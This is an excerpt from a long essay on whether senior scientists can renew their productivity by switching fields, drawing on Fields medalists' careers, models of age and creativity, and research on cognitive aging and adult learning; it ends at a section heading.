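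The rise from 2.3 to 5.1 years may have occurred because mathematicians who switched fields had to retrain, but Borjas and Doran caution that cause and effect could run the other way. Competition from the émigrés may have made it harder to prove or publish anything new in the old field, and mathematicians who had gone years without a paper may then have switched fields. The data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

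The division into two groups is also crude. Someone who moves from partial differential equations to the closely related field of fluid mechanics has left the Soviet-style fields, while someone who moves from differential equations to probability is still within them.

More productive mathematicians had shorter delays. After 1992, the extra time for a first paper outside the Soviet-style fields grew by about 1.5 years for mathematicians who had published one paper a year, but by only about 0.2 years for those who had published two. This is encouraging for eminent mathematicians who want to change fields, but the most prolific were the least likely to leave those fields in response to the émigrés, and those who did leave may have had unusually good opportunities elsewhere.

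### Five medalists in new fields

Individual careers give a better idea of how long a larger move takes. Borjas and Doran name René Thom, David Mumford and Stephen Smale as medalists who later applied mathematics to distant subjects. The table adds Michael Freedman and Vladimir Voevodsky, two more of their 47 medalists. Ages are the year minus the year of birth, figures in brackets are years since the move, and the dates of the moves are approximate. Like the list of physicists who entered biology, this list is subject to survivorship bias.

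| Mathematician | Medal | Move | First result | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thom | 1958, age 35 | 1963, age 40, biological form | 1968, theory of how embryos take shape (5) | 1972, catastrophe theory (9) |
| Smale | 1966, age 36 | 1972, age 42, economics | 1973, conditions for an efficient economy (1) | 1976, a way to reach market equilibrium (4) |
| Mumford | 1974, age 37 | 1983, age 46, computer vision | 1985, a method for finding edges in images (2) | 1989, full theory of the method (6) |
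| Freedman | 1986, age 35 | 1997, age 46, quantum computing | 1998, computing with quantum fields (1) | 2002, proof that braided particles can run any quantum program (5) |
| Voevodsky | 2002, age 36 | 2005, age 39, formal proof | 2006, note on new foundations (1) | 2009, univalence axiom (4) |
| Voevodsky | 2002, age 36 | 2007, age 41, population genetics | None | None |

Leaving out the genetics project, the mathematicians took a median of one year to reach a first result and five years to reach their best-known one. The physicists who entered biology took about two and a half years to reach the first and six to reach the second. Mumford and Freedman both moved more than 20 years after their doctorates, so they join the short list of senior scientists who succeeded in a new field.

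Mumford had spent two decades in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. He and another mathematician, Jayant Shah, then asked how a computer could divide an image into regions. They gave every possible division a score, with the lowest score marking the best division. The score rises with the difference between a simplified version of the image and the original, the roughness of each region, and the total length of the edges.

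Take a row of four pixels with brightness 10, 12, 50 and 52. In a simplified version of the method, each region has a single brightness, and each edge costs 100. With no edges, every pixel gets the average of 31, and the squared errors add up to 1,604. One edge in the middle gives regions of 11 and 51, at a cost of

*1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 100 = 104*

Separating all four pixels removes the errors but adds 300 in edge penalties, so the single edge is best. Engineers widely used and extended the method, and it led to new problems in pure mathematics. In 2006, Mumford received the Shaw Prize, a major international award, for his work on vision as well as geometry. Neural networks have since replaced formulas of this kind in most practical computer vision.

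Smale changed subject repeatedly. Borjas and Doran credit his work after the medal with building the mathematical foundation of chaos theory, but he had found his most famous example of chaos, the horseshoe map, around 1960, six years before he won. His work in economics is a better example of what the medal made possible. Economists knew that prices may never settle if sellers simply raise the price of whatever is scarce. In 1976 Smale described a process that reaches equilibrium under broad conditions by accounting for how demand for each good responds to every price. Donald Saari and Carl Simon soon showed that any such process needs far more information than real markets are likely to use. At 77, Smale published an influential model of flocking birds with Felipe Cucker.

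Thom had a more troubled reception. He wanted to explain how gradual changes in an embryo produce sudden changes of form. For example, a ball might rest in a valley whose height at position *x* is *x*³ + *ax*. When *a* is −3, the valley's bottom is at *x* = 1. As *a* rises, the valley becomes shallower, and when *a* reaches 0, the valley disappears and the ball rolls away. Thom argued that when no more than four quantities control such a system, its sudden changes take only seven basic forms.

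The Week's *How winning awards can drag down productivity* suggests Thom may be more famous for catastrophe theory than for the work that won him the medal. But much of the theory's fame came from the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman, who applied it to prison riots, stock market crashes and aggression in dogs. In 1977 Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked these applications in Nature for relying on vague assumptions and weak evidence, and Smale published a critical review of Zeeman's work the following year. The mathematics is still useful in optics, where it describes the bright lines that form when curved surfaces focus light, but it did not transform biology as Thom had hoped.

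Freedman's move required less new mathematics. He had won the medal for work on four-dimensional shapes, and in 1997 he joined Microsoft to work on quantum computers. Such computers are prone to errors because small disturbances destroy the information they hold. The physicist Alexei Kitaev had proposed storing the information in how certain particles wind around one another to form a braid, which a small disturbance does not undo. Freedman had reached similar ideas through topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending. With Michael Larsen and Zhenghan Wang, he proved that braiding suitable particles can carry out any quantum computation.

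Microsoft built a research program around this approach, and physicists took it seriously. Experiments have progressed much more slowly than the theory. A team that Microsoft supported reported strong evidence for the necessary particles in 2018 but retracted the paper in 2021. When Microsoft announced a chip based on these particles in 2025, other physicists questioned the evidence. Freedman and his colleagues produced important theorems within about five years, but the practical value of those theorems is still uncertain nearly three decades after he joined Microsoft.

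### Voevodsky's two attempts

Vladimir Voevodsky won the Fields Medal for connecting algebraic geometry with topology. In about 2007 he began trying to reconstruct the history of populations from the genes of living people. The project took up much of his time for roughly two years before he decided that what he had developed was useless. In a 2012 interview he described it as perhaps the greatest scientific failure of his life. A study based on publications would not record this work.

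Voevodsky's other move, into computer-checked proofs, began with mistakes in his own subject. He had discovered an error in one of his proofs years after publishing it, and he worried that modern proofs had become too complicated for people to check reliably. He wanted mathematicians to write proofs that a computer could verify, but existing systems made this awkward, partly because they treated equivalent objects as different. For example, mathematicians can number a list from 0 or from 1 without changing anything important, but a computer may need a separate proof for each version. Voevodsky's univalence axiom lets a proof about one structure carry over to any equivalent structure.

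Logicians and computer scientists took up the idea quickly. In 2012 and 2013 Voevodsky helped lead a year-long program on it at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where the participants wrote a textbook together. The idea has since become an active area of research. Mathematicians were slower to adopt it. Mathlib, the large library of computer-checked mathematics that many of them now use, does not rely on his axiom.

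## Does output fall with age, or with time spent in one field?

Mumford and Freedman were both 46 when they left the subjects that had won them Fields Medals, an age by which many people assume a mathematician's best work is over. Scientists' output does usually fall later in life, but researchers disagree about why. If aging itself is the cause, scientists who change fields can expect their output to keep falling. If the cause is that people use up their good ideas about a subject, a new subject might help.

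Age and time in a field are hard to separate because for most scientists they rise together. Someone who enters physics at 25 and stays has spent 20 years there by 45 and 30 years by 55. Researchers can tell the two effects apart only by studying people who started late or changed fields, and most samples contain few of them.

### The age curve

The psychologist Harvey Lehman made the best-known early counts of discoveries by age, using important discoveries recorded in histories of science. In *Age and Achievement* (1953), he reported that chemists were most productive in their late twenties, and mathematicians and physicists in their early thirties. Simple counts can exaggerate the decline with age because fewer scientists are alive at older ages, so Lehman counted discoveries per person still alive.

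Output peaks at different ages in different fields. According to a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, quoted in Pmarchive's *Age and the Entrepreneur*, output in pure mathematics and theoretical physics peaks in the late twenties or early thirties and later falls to less than a quarter of its maximum. In history, philosophy and medicine, it peaks in the late forties or fifties and then hardly falls. In *Does Creativity Decline with Age?*, Simonton argues that aging brains alone are unlikely to explain such differences. Aging might still explain some of them if mathematics depends more than history does on abilities that fade early.

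The age at which Nobel winners do their prize-winning work has also risen. In *Age dynamics in scientific creativity* (2011), Benjamin Jones and Bruce Weinberg examined 525 Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine. Before 1905, about two-thirds of winners had done their prize-winning work before 40 and about 20 percent before 30, according to Kellogg's *Scientific productivity increases with age* (2011). By 2000, almost nobody did such work before 30. The news site ZME Science reports that only 19 percent of the great achievements in physics, and almost none in chemistry, came by the age of 40.

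In physics, the share of prize-winning work done by people under 40 rose to a peak of 78 percent in 1934 and then fell. The peak followed the arrival of quantum mechanics, when physicists in their twenties could contribute without mastering much of the older theory. Jones and Weinberg found that the age of discovery varied more over time than across fields, and that it followed changes in how long scientists trained and how much of the best work was theoretical. Brains presumably aged at much the same rate throughout this period, so the state of a field must strongly affect when people do their best work in it.

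Nobel Prizes probably understate how much good work older scientists do. Chemistry World reports that, by Rasmus Bjørk's count, physicists waited an average of 23.5 years between their best work and the prize. With that wait, a physicist who made a great discovery at 65 would have to live to about 88 to receive it.

### More to learn before starting

First contributions now come later partly because there is more to learn. Jones (2004), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, developed a model of this burden of knowledge. He pictured all knowledge as a circle, on which each inventor picks a section to master. The cost of the necessary education is

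*(breadth of the section × depth of knowledge)*^ε

where ε is a positive number. If the depth doubles, a new inventor can either learn twice as much or master a section half as wide. Inventors with narrower expertise need more partners. Ted Hoff of Intel had the idea for the microprocessor and developed its architecture with two colleagues, but they needed a fourth person, Federico Faggin, to turn it into a working chip.

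Jones tested the model on patents, using the ages of 55,000 inventors. The average age at first invention rose by 0.6 years per decade. Team size grew by 17 percent per decade, and a measure of specialization by 6 percent. Inventors in fields with more existing knowledge specialized more and worked in larger teams, but they did not start later than others.

Someone changing fields can learn a narrow part of the new field and find partners who know the rest. But learning takes up a larger share of the career an older newcomer has left. Five years of study is an eighth of a 40-year career that starts at 25, but a quarter of the 20 years left to someone who moves at 45 and retires at 65.

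### A limited stock of ideas

The burden of knowledge explains why careers start late, but not why output eventually falls. Simonton proposed an explanation in a 1997 model, which the psychologist David Hambrick summarized (Hambrick, 1998). Each person starts with a limited stock of potential ideas. New ideas occur at a rate *a* times the stock that remains, and the person completes them at a rate *b* times the number in development. Output at career age *t* is then proportional to

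*e*^(−*at*) − *e*^(−*bt*)

Output rises at first because ideas take time to develop, and later falls because fewer remain. It peaks at

*t* = ln(*b*/*a*) / (*b* − *a*)

With Simonton's typical values of *a* = 0.04 and *b* = 0.05, the peak comes after about 22 years. The table is for a very prolific scientist with a stock of 300 ideas, each of which becomes one paper.

| Career age | Ideas still to come | In development | Papers finished | Papers per year |
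|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 201 | 77 | 22 | 3.8 |
| 22 | 124 | 98 | 77 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 61 | 80 | 160 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 27 | 49 | 224 | 2.5 |

In the model, a person who starts at 20 peaks at 42 and still works at half the peak rate at 80, which agrees with Simonton's summary of the evidence. The rate at 80 is slightly higher than the average for the first decade, which is 2.2 papers a year. UC Davis' *Piqued About Your Creative Peak in Life?* also mentions this feature of the model.

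The rates differ by field. Simonton expected them to be higher in fields with few, abstract concepts, such as mathematics or poetry. Doubling both rates halves the time to peak output, from 22 years to 11.

The model fits average careers well, but many other processes would produce a similar curve. For instance, administrative duties build up over a career and take time from research. Hambrick points out that nobody can measure a person's stock of ideas in advance, so the main evidence for the stock is the curve it is meant to explain.

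### Would a switch restart the clock?

Simonton's model measures time from the start of a career, not from birth. Changing fields would reset this career age to zero only if the move replaced the ideas the person had already used. In that case, someone who moved at 45 would peak at 67.

Simonton describes people who did their best work in their sixties or seventies, often after decades in uninspiring jobs. When they started, they still had most of their ideas to come, whereas in Simonton's model a scientist who began at 25 has already had 55 percent of their ideas by 45. The late starters therefore don't show that switching fields would restore an established scientist's output.

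Simonton's view of creative ideas as new combinations of existing ones, however, gives good reason to expect some renewal. A scientist who knows 100 concepts can form 4,950 pairs of them. Learning 20 concepts from another field adds 190 pairs among the new concepts and 2,000 that join a new concept to an old one. Most of these pairs will be useless, but few people in either field will have tried them. This kind of renewal adds to what the scientist already knows, so it would not send output back to zero as a restart would.

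In the model, a true restart at 45 would lower a scientist's total output for decades. Suppose that the scientist in the table, who began at 25, gets a full new stock of 300 ideas at 45 but drops all unfinished work. The model gives about 6 papers in the first five years after the move, compared with 25 for staying. Annual output would overtake that of staying after about 14 years, at 59, but total output since the move would not catch up until 83. Both ages would be later if the scientist had to spend time learning the new field before having any ideas.

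Scientists who actually switched fields seem to have done better than this. The physicists who entered biology and the Fields medalists who changed fields typically needed only five or six years to reach a major result. Both lists are biased toward successes, but someone starting from scratch would usually need much longer, so these scientists evidently kept much of their ability when they switched.

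The best-known evidence for renewal comes from *Identification of Scientists Making Long-Term, High-Impact Contributions* (1993), by Robert Root-Bernstein, Maurine Bernstein and Helen Garnier. They examined 40 scientists whom the psychologist Bernice Eiduson had begun interviewing in 1958. Those who kept producing influential work for decades tended to study several problems at once and to change problems often, an average of 43 times in their first 100 papers.

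This fits the idea that new problems keep scientists productive, but the same pattern would appear if people with many ideas took up more problems. The sample is small, and 43 changes in 100 papers must include many returns to earlier subjects. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite tendency among physicists, although they measured citations per paper rather than lasting influence.

Scientists who move furthest from their original subject don't seem to publish more, as we would expect if the change greatly renewed their ideas. Lab Manager's *Advancing the Science of Science* describes a study in which scientists who had moved far from their original topics were rare, and just as productive as those who had stayed close. Yu and colleagues likewise found that physicists who changed direction published no faster. Most of these moves were gradual, so a dip in output followed by a recovery might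 not have shown up. Overall, the evidence counts against a full renewal but is compatible with a modest one.

### Fewer papers, but similar odds

An age curve shows how much people produce, not how good each piece of work is. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied the careers of thousands of scientists in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016) and found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize in physics for his first paper, and John Fenn won one in chemistry for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

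Most scientists nevertheless published their most cited paper within 20 years of their first. Both findings can be true because scientists publish more papers in some periods than in others. Suppose a physicist writes 40 papers before turning 50 and 20 afterward. If each is equally likely to be the best, the chance that the best comes after 50 is

*20 / 60 = 1/3*

If a scientist writes 60 papers, each has the same 1 in 60 chance of being the most cited, whether it was written at age 30 or age 60. To test this, Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers and left the publication dates alone. The timing of the most cited papers had the same distribution in the shuffled careers as in the real ones, so the number of papers published in each period was enough to explain when the most cited ones appeared.

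Sinatra and colleagues then modeled the impact of a paper as

*impact = Q × p*

where *Q* belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career, and *p* is the potential of the particular project, which is a matter of luck. They estimated the variance of the logarithm of *Q* at 0.21 and that of *p* at 0.93. Luck therefore accounts for

*0.93 / (0.93 + 0.21) ≈ 82%*

of the variation between papers on this scale. The rest is still large enough that a scientist's past papers say something about the next one, while age adds little.

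It is uncertain whether *Q* stays the same after a scientist switches fields. Sinatra and colleagues describe *Q* as the ability to use available knowledge, and a newcomer has less knowledge to use. The pivot penalty suggests that *Q* falls at first, although Hill and colleagues found no sign that the drop is larger for experienced researchers.

A study that Huifeng Yu and Weinberg worked on found that scientists become less innovative over their careers. According to Lab Manager, the decline appears in citations and in how often scientists use the latest ideas. The decline is easy to miss because less innovative scientists tend to leave research. Suppose five scientists average 40 citations a paper and five average 20, so the group averages 30. If everyone's average then falls by a quarter, to 30 and 15, and the weaker five stop publishing, the group's new papers still average 30.

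The shuffling test avoids this error because it compares scientists only with themselves. But the position of one outstanding paper depends so much on luck that the test could miss a mild decline in a person's typical paper. The odds that a given paper will be outstanding probably fall much less with age than the age curve suggests, and may not fall at all.

### How many careers follow the curve?

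The average curve also describes individuals poorly. In *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016) collected the publications of 2,453 computer science professors in the United States and Canada. On average, output peaked about five years after a professor's first appointment, fell slowly for another five years and then leveled off.

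Way and colleagues fitted two straight lines, one before a turning point and one after, to the output of each of the 1,091 professors with 10 to 25 years of experience. Only about 20 percent showed a clear early rise followed by a slower decline. For others, output fell and then rose, rose at two different rates, or had no clear turning point. Output peaked most often in the fifth year, but some professors peaked in their first year and others in their latest.

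The 20 percent figure partly reflects strict criteria and fairly short careers. *Universal productivity patterns in research careers* (2023) used a different method and found that output rose and then declined for 65 percent of senior researchers, a much higher share than among younger ones. The curve may therefore describe many complete careers without being much help in predicting when a particular person will peak. Simonton himself held that knowing who someone is helps much more in predicting their output than knowing their age.

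### Do older scientists resist new ideas?

Haochuan Cui and colleagues published a study of 12.5 million scientists in *Science* in May 2026. Over a career, novelty (connecting ideas that nobody had connected before) rose, while disruption (replacing old ideas with new ones) fell (Steimer, 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*). The work that scientists cited also grew older by about one month for each year of their careers, or only 20 months after 20 years, which Cui and colleagues call the nostalgia effect.

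James Evans, a co-author, told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas." The measure of disruption is too indirect to support such a strong claim. It depends on whether later papers cite a paper without citing the sources it used:

*D = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)*

*N₁* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper, *N₂* the number that cite both it and its sources, and *N₃* the number that cite only the sources. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper with three citations can score (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33 and so count as disruptive. By this measure, Iraq and Nigeria have the most disruptive science, with more than half of their papers scoring above zero, compared with 27 percent in China. Larrègue and Gingras conclude that the index reflects citation habits, which may differ between young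 and old scientists.

The decline seems real, however one interprets it. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) checked for it in 23 million papers with at least five citations each. Several measures fell with academic age, and those related to disruption fell most.

None of this separates age from time in a field. Cui and colleagues count academic age from a scientist's first publication, so a physicist who moved into biology at 45 has the same academic age as one who first published in the same year and stayed in physics. Testing whether a move makes scientists more open to new ideas would require comparing people of the same age who had spent different lengths of time in their current fields.

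### Broad experience before specializing

Some of the best scientists had varied experience long before they were established. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. They compared the very best with those just below them. In science, for example, they compared Nobel laureates with winners of major national awards. The laureates had spent more time on other disciplines, professions and arts, and had progressed more slowly at first. German laureates, for instance, took longer to become full professors than winners of the country's highest science award.

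Among scientists, laureates had moderately broader experience than winners of lesser awards, by 0.58 standard deviations. If breadth follows a normal distribution, a randomly chosen laureate would have broader experience than a randomly chosen winner of a lesser award about 66 percent of the time. Breadth may not have caused the laureates' success, since people with unusual energy or curiosity might both try more things and make better discoveries.

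Güllich and colleagues suggest that varied experience helps people find the discipline that suits them best and makes them better at learning later. The second effect would help someone changing fields, but it would favor people who already had broad experience over lifelong specialists. Much of the breadth in these studies came from hobbies, or from before the scientists had settled on a specialty, so a first change of direction at 50 might not have the same benefit.

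The review also covers two studies of people already working in their fields. Simonton studied 911 operas by 59 famous composers and found that an opera was less likely to succeed if its composer had already written many in the same genre, but more likely to succeed if the composer had written many works across all genres. Lu Liu and colleagues studied the careers of artists, film directors and 20,040 scientists. They found that hot streaks, runs of several years in which people produced their most successful work, usually followed a period of trying different subjects or styles. During a streak, people tended to concentrate on one subject or style.

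## How well do adults past 40 learn a new technical subject?

A new subject can renew a scientist's ideas only if the scientist manages to learn it, often in middle age. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of ability that affect such learning. Fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar material, includes reasoning, speed of thought, and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Crystallized ability is the knowledge and skill a person already has, such as vocabulary or a command of algebra. People usually have less fluid ability at 50 than at 25 but more crystallized ability, though much of the extra knowledge may be about other subjects.

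### From 20 to 70

Salthouse's *Trajectories of Normal Cognitive Aging* compared the scores of 5,098 American adults on 13 tests. Speed fell almost in a straight line from early adulthood. Memory and reasoning fell slowly at first and then faster, while vocabulary rose until people were in their sixties.

In *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?* (2015), Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine estimated the ages at which different cognitive abilities peak, using data from 48,537 online participants and older results from standard IQ and memory tests. According to MIT News' *The rise and fall of cognitive skills*, processing speed peaked at 18 or 19, short-term memory improved until about 25 and began to drop at about 35, and vocabulary peaked in the late sixties or early seventies. The astronomer David Hogg, quoted in Gelman (2015), objected that people who play online games may not represent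 the general population. The IQ test results partly address this objection because they also show abilities peaking at very different ages, although they put the vocabulary peak earlier, in the late forties.

Estimates of how much fluid ability people lose vary widely. Kaufman (2021), in *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, reviews results from the Wechsler scales, the most widely used adult IQ tests. When people of different ages took the same test, the ability to solve new problems quickly began to fall in the mid-forties, by about five IQ points a decade. The loss by 55 would be about a third of a standard deviation, which is 15 points. Kaufman also compared people born in the same years who took the tests 25 years apart. Their scores fell by 0.77 to 0.9 standard deviations, and the youngest group was about 25 at the start. At that rate, the loss between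 25 and 55 would be about one standard deviation.

Some of the apparent slowing may not be slower thinking. von Krause, Radev and Voss (2022), in *Mental speed is high until age 60*, analyzed 1.2 million people who had sorted words and pictures online by pressing one of two keys. They used a model in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough for a decision. In simplified form,

*response time = evidence required / speed of gathering it + time to press the key*

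Suppose a 25-year-old requires 10 units of evidence before answering, gathers 20 units a second and takes 0.3 seconds to press the key. The response takes 10/20 + 0.3 = 0.8 seconds. A 50-year-old who gathers evidence just as fast, but requires 12 units and takes 0.35 seconds to press the key, responds in 12/20 + 0.35 = 0.95 seconds.

Von Krause and colleagues estimated that people get faster at gathering evidence until about 30 and slow down noticeably only after 60. Between those ages, they respond more slowly because they become more cautious and take longer to move. The task was very easy, however, and in an earlier study with a wider range of tasks, *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence*, mental speed fell steadily between about 30 and 60.

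### Why the studies disagree

Most of the gloomier findings come from cross-sectional studies, which compare people of different ages at one time. These comparisons mix the effects of age with differences between generations. For instance, 65-year-olds may do worse than 25-year-olds partly because they spent fewer years at school. Longitudinal studies avoid this problem by testing the same people repeatedly, and in these studies scores often hold steady or rise until about 60.

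But people tend to do better on a test they have taken before. Salthouse (2014) illustrates this with a memory study from Sweden. People born in 1949 took the tests at 40 and again at 45, and their average score rose by 2.08 points. Others born in the same year took the tests for the first time at 45, and they scored 1.26 points lower than people of their generation had scored at 40. The value of practice was therefore about

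*2.08 − (−1.26) = 3.34 points*

A standard deviation on this scale is 10 points, so practice added about a third of a standard deviation, which turned a small loss into a small gain.

Longitudinal studies also lose participants. In *Cognitive dedifferentiation in later life*, which followed people from age 70 to 82, those who scored slightly lower at the start were more likely to miss later rounds. If the people who leave are also declining faster, the results will underestimate how much people decline with age.

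Salthouse concludes that, at least before 65, practice distorts longitudinal results more than generational differences distort cross-sectional ones. *Age and cognitive decline in the UK Biobank* supports the opposite view. It found much smaller declines in British adults when the same people retook the tests than when it compared age groups, and it attributed most of the difference to generation. But practice could produce the same pattern, so Salthouse's comparison of first-time test takers from the same generation seems to be better evidence. That comparison suggests that fluid ability declines before 60, though how much is still uncertain.

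### Does regular use prevent decline?

*Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) retested 3,263 German adults on literacy and numeracy about three and a half years after their first test. It added up the average changes at each age to estimate how skills develop from 16 to 65. Literacy peaked at 46 and then fell slightly, while numeracy peaked at 41 and fell more. Having taken the first test probably had little effect on scores in the second, because most people got different questions and nobody had learned their first score.

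Workers who read and calculated more often than average showed no decline in their reading and math skills before age 65. Among those who did so less often, these skills began to decline in the mid-thirties. If use prevents decline, scientists should be well protected, since they read and calculate often. But Hanushek and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show this, because people who stay mentally sharp may choose to read and calculate more.

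The result for frequent users also depends on a questionable statistical correction. A very high score usually includes some luck, so people chosen for their high scores tend to do worse on a second test. Hanushek and colleagues therefore adjusted a person's change upward if the first score was above average. But they chose the frequent users for their habits rather than their scores, so good and bad luck should roughly cancel out in that group, and the correction may hide some real decline.

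Suppose that frequent users score 0.3 standard deviations above average and that the correction adds a fifth of this, or 0.06, over three and a half years. Between the ages of 45 and 65, the additions come to

*0.06 × 20 / 3.5 ≈ 0.34 standard deviations*

Without the correction, frequent users lost numeracy after 40. The tests also cover everyday reading and arithmetic, which are much easier than a new branch of science.

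Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski combined 16 traits into an index of psychological functioning and found that it peaked between ages 55 and 60 (Gignac 2025, *Worried about turning 60?*). The late peak depends on which traits they included. In one version, personality traits such as conscientiousness and emotional stability make up 45 percent of the index (Petrova 2026, *When do humans reach their psychological peak?*). These traits help people run a company or finish a long project, but reasoning and the ability to adapt to changing rules are probably more important for learning a technical subject, and both decline with age.

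Petrova reports that older people are much better at abandoning a failing project after investing time or money in it, and this improvement could still help someone who changes fields.

### The exceptional 55-year-old

Eminent scientists start far above average, so they can lose some fluid ability and still have plenty. A mathematician whose reasoning at 25 was three standard deviations above the average for that age did better than 99.9 percent of their peers. Losing half a standard deviation by 55 would still leave this person ahead of 99.4 percent of 25-year-olds, and losing a whole one would leave them ahead of 97.7 percent. An eminent scientist of 55 should therefore have no trouble following a graduate course.

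Competing at a research frontier is harder, because the rivals are exceptional too. Suppose the young researchers in the new field also average three standard deviations above the general population, and their scores vary half as much as the population's. The mathematician would have been average among them at 25, but after losing half a population standard deviation would be ahead of only 16 percent of them.

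This calculation assumes that brilliant people decline as fast as everyone else. Kaufman reports that the rate of decline on the Wechsler scales is about the same at every level of education, and that a study of older and younger professors at Berkeley found the usual pattern. Other psychologists believe that education gives some protection. Individuals also vary widely around any average, as *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* showed in 14,389 adults from three long-running studies.

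Fluid ability is only part of what makes a good researcher. Scientists who stay in one field can make up for slower reasoning with a deeper knowledge of its problems. Those who leave lose some of this advantage while their fluid ability is falling, unless their old knowledge is useful in the new field.

### What happens when older adults study?

Tests of reasoning and memory measure learning indirectly, but studies of job training measure it directly. *Does Job-Related Training Performance Decline With Age?* (1996), by Jennifer Kubeck and colleagues, combined earlier studies of such training. The correlation between age and mastery of the material was −0.26, so someone one standard deviation older than average would score about a quarter of a standard deviation below average. Older people also took longer to finish the training, and this correlation was stronger, at 0.42.

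Thomas Ng and Daniel Feldman found almost no relationship between age and training performance in a later review, *The Relationship of Age to Ten Dimensions of Job Performance* (2008). The two reviews covered different studies. Employees usually train for work related to what they already do, so older people can use their experience. Experience helps much less with a laboratory task that is new to everyone.

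In *Word-Processing Training and Retraining* (2001), Neil Charness and colleagues taught a new word processor to young, middle-aged and older adults, some of whom already knew another one. Among beginners, the older learners took longer and performed worse afterward. The age difference in performance was smaller among experienced users, although the older ones still needed more time.

Margaret Beier and Phillip Ackerman tested learning under conditions closer to those of a scientist studying a new subject. In *Age, Ability, and the Role of Prior Knowledge on the Acquisition of New Domain Knowledge* (2005), about 200 adults aged 19 to 68 learned about heart disease and photocopying technology, partly from a video and partly by studying at home at their own pace. Prior knowledge helped people learn, especially about heart disease, which older participants had had more opportunity to learn about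 before the study.

Intellectual curiosity also predicts how much adults know about a subject, even after accounting for intelligence, according to work by Ackerman described in Scientific American's *When Does Intelligence Peak?* People's appetite for difficult mental work tends to decline with age, according to Petrova, but a scientist who chooses to start again at 50 has presumably kept more of it than most.

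Experience in a related skill does not always help enough. A large trial at American veterans' hospitals compared open hernia surgery with laparoscopic surgery, in which the surgeon works through small incisions and watches a screen. Leigh Neumayer and colleagues examined the surgeons' results in *Proficiency of Surgeons in Inguinal Hernia Repair* (2005). Among surgeons with little laparoscopic experience, those aged 45 or older had more patients whose hernias returned, despite their years of open surgery. Age may not be the whole explanation, because younger surgeons were more likely to have encountered laparoscopic methods during their training, while many older ones had to learn them alongside a full practice.

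The evidence on programming comes from people who were already motivated. Philip Guo's *Older Adults Learning Computer Programming* (2017) reports a survey of 504 people aged 60 to 85 who were learning to program online. Some complained of poor memory or concentration, while others had practical difficulties, such as having nobody to ask or using software that kept changing. The survey could not reach those who had given up.

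In *Is Programming Knowledge Related to Age?* (2013), Patrick Morrison and Emerson Murphy-Hill studied users of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Users' reputation scores rose with age into their fifties, and older programmers seemed to know about as much about recent technologies as younger ones did. These programmers were learning more about their own field, so the study provides little evidence about how well a physicist who has never written software would learn to do so.

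In *Critical Evidence* (2003), Kenji Hakuta, Ellen Bialystok and Edward Wiley studied language learning in a much larger sample, using census records of 2.3 million immigrants to the United States. People who had arrived later in life reported speaking English less well, but the decline was gradual, with no sudden drop at any age. Immigrants with more schooling reported better English at every age of arrival.

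These studies suggest that a well-educated person of 50 can learn difficult material but will probably take longer than a 25-year-old, especially if little of it is familiar. None of them tested eminent scientists or material as hard as current scientific research, so they do not show how much longer a Fields medalist would need.

### Time and status

Senior researchers may learn slowly because they have little time to study. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American universities and funding agencies, scientists with federal grants estimated that administrative requirements took up about 44 percent of their research time on those projects. Many also teach, supervise students and sit on committees.

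Suppose a new field takes a doctoral student 1,000 hours to learn, at 40 hours a week. The student needs 25 weeks. A 55-year-old who learns at two-thirds of the student's speed needs 1,500 hours, or about 38 weeks at the same 40 hours. But a professor who can spare only eight hours a week needs

*1,500 / 8 ≈ 188 weeks*

or more than three and a half years. Lack of time then causes a much longer delay than age does, and an employer can do something about it.

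Established scientists also have more to lose by becoming beginners. A famous professor may be embarrassed to ask a graduate student a basic question. Professors may also have a laboratory to fund and students whose careers depend on the old field, so they often keep working in it while they learn the new one.

High status can get in the way of learning even within a profession. *Disrupted Routines* (2001), by Amy Edmondson, Richard Bohmer and Gary Pisano, followed 16 hospitals that adopted a new method of heart surgery. All 16 had excellent surgical departments, but some mastered the method while others used it little or gave it up. The rank of the surgeon in charge did not explain the difference. The successful surgeons told their teams that they needed help and made it easy for nurses and technicians to point out mistakes.

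## Does problem-solving skill carry over to an unfamiliar field?

Scientists who change fields have less to learn if the skills that made them successful also work in the new field. Psychologists call this transfer. Near transfer is between similar tasks, such as driving one car and then another. Far transfer is between very different domains. Schools once taught Latin, for example, partly in the hope that it would improve pupils' reasoning in other subjects. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that a skill transfers to the extent that the old and new tasks share common elements. If so, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare.

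Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, listed nine dimensions on which two tasks can differ. Three concern the skill: whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle, whether success means more speed, more accuracy or a better approach, and whether people must notice for themselves that the skill applies. The other six concern the setting: the subject matter, the place, the time since learning, the purpose, whether people work alone or together, and the form of the task. When a physicist moves into biology, the subject matter changes a lot but the purpose hardly changes, since both jobs are research. Barnett and Ceci therefore thought it misguided to look for a single figure for how much skill carries over to a very different task.

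### How much of expertise is knowledge?

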